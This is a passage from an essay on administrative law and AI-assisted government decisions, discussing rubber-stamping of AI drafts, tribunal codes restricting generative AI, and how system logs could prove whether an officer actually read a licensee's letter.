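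The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale discusses, is more tolerant of rubber-stamping. He argues that it can be a reasonable way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions with limited resources. An experienced supervisor may do more good by signing a careful colleague's drafts and spending the time saved on difficult files. That could well be true of an office as a whole, but it does not answer the guard's complaint if the Act required somebody to consider this letter and nobody did.

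### Heavy workloads

Officials who turn to AI often have too many cases, and AI has made the problem worse. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. According to Kyrou, one reason is that people without lawyers use AI to write submissions that may look compelling but contain irrelevant arguments or invented cases. The other side or the tribunal then has to find out what is real.

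Chief Justice Mortimer of the Federal Court, who decided *Stambe*, has responded by looking for ways to use AI herself. In a February 2026 paper quoted by Kyrou, she said the court was investigating closed AI tools that could organise what such litigants provide into a coherent chronological statement of their claims. Like the Home Office's summaries, this statement would be used in place of the original, but it may have the advantage that the litigant, who knows the case best, could see and correct it before a judge relies on it.

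There is a respectable argument for going further. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point out that human officials are also prone to well-documented errors and biases, individually and in groups. A tired officer with 40 files can also miss page five of a letter. *Administrative Decision-Making with Generative AI* (2026) proposes that agencies make language models draw on documents retrieved from a chosen collection, and adopt fixed procedures for checking their output. Its premise is that agencies can then have the benefits of the models and keep their decisions accountable.

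Checking the tool's output uses some of the time the tool saves, and an agency under pressure will be tempted to skip it. But an agency can check properly and still save time. If Nevada's referees spent an hour on the transcript and evidence in addition to five minutes on the draft, each ruling would still take almost two hours less than before. The legal objection is to the five-minute review, and an agency that allows time for the longer one has a much better defence.

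### Stricter rules for tribunals

The Administrative Review Tribunal has chosen not to use AI for deciding cases at all. The Administrative Review Tribunal states on its website that it does not use AI for its review decisions and has no intention of doing so. Kyrou quotes the code of conduct for its non-judicial members, which dates from October 2024. Members must not use generative AI to:

- get guidance on the outcome of a case
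- produce any part of their reasons
- get feedback on reasons they have already written.

They also may not enter any Tribunal information into a generative AI application, which in effect rules out AI summaries of the file. They may use AI for general research if they check the results.

Australia's chief justices adopted a similar rule for judges in March 2026, though they allow "supportive uses" without defining them. Kyrou thinks these can be hard to distinguish from prohibited uses, because a tool meant to improve clarity may change the legal meaning of a sentence. The Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal's *Practice Note* also states that members will not use AI to make decisions.

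Kyrou supports the prohibition partly because weighing competing considerations calls for human values, and partly because judges and members who rely on AI may lose the skill of deciding. Boughey mentions a similar concern about students, which people have called "cognitive surrender". The prohibition also has an evidentiary benefit that Kyrou does not discuss. If members write every word themselves, a court can keep treating their reasons as a record of what they thought.

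A breach of the code would not automatically make a decision invalid, because Parliament did not make compliance with the code a condition of the power. A breach would still help an applicant argue that the member had not personally made the decision. The code does not apply to the departmental officers whose decisions the Tribunal reviews. An officer could therefore rely on an AI summary and an AI draft at the first stage, while the member who reconsiders the case may use neither.

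### What the system records

Software can record to the second how officials spend their time, which paper files rarely show. Such records may make a failure to consider a matter easier to prove than it was in *Carrascalao*, and may equally protect an officer who did consider it.

| Record | What it can help to prove | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Whether the officer opened the letter, and whether that was before the recommendation appeared | An officer may open a document without reading it, or read a printed copy that leaves no trace |
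| Approval time | Whether there was enough time for the work | A long gap may be a lunch break |
| Edits to a draft | That the officer read the draft and found something to change | A good draft may need no changes, and some edits only fix commas |
| Overrides | That officers could disagree and sometimes did | A general rate reveals little about one case |
| Saved prompts and outputs | What the officer asked for and what the officer saw | They do not show what the officer made of it |

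Suppose the log in the guard's case shows that the officer opened the case at 10:14:05, opened the program's draft reasons at 10:14:20 and signed them at 10:14:55, but has no entry for the letter. The draft contains the sentence "I have carefully considered the licensee's representations." The guard's lawyers would still have to rule out a paper copy and an earlier visit to the file. If they can, the log contradicts the signed reasons on the point the guard has to prove, and the inference that the officer did not read the letter is safer if the officer does not give evidence.

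Another officer opens a different guard's letter at 9:31. At 9:43 she types a note: "Says he was protecting a colleague. No statement from the colleague. Ask for one?" The system shows her the program's rating only after she has saved the note. She decides not to ask for the statement, changes a paragraph of the draft to address the guard's explanation, and cancels the licence at 10:01. The guard may have a complaint about the missing statement, but he would struggle to prove that she had not considered his letter. Her note is better evidence that she did than the half-hour she spent on the case, because it contains a detail from the letter and a doubt of her own, and she wrote it before the program could influence her.

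A department that wants such evidence must decide in advance to keep it. It must save the summary the officer saw, because running the program again may produce different text. For the rest of the record, the Administrative Review Tribunal's practice direction is a sensible minimum. The Tribunal expects people who use generative AI in its proceedings to be able to explain which tool they used, how they used it, how they checked the output and who checked it.

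Officers will also learn what the system measures. If a department flags every approval made in under five minutes, some officers will open the letter, leave it on the screen and answer their email. A court deciding whether an officer considered the letter will then learn more from a sentence in the officer's own words about what the guard wrote than from the recorded time.
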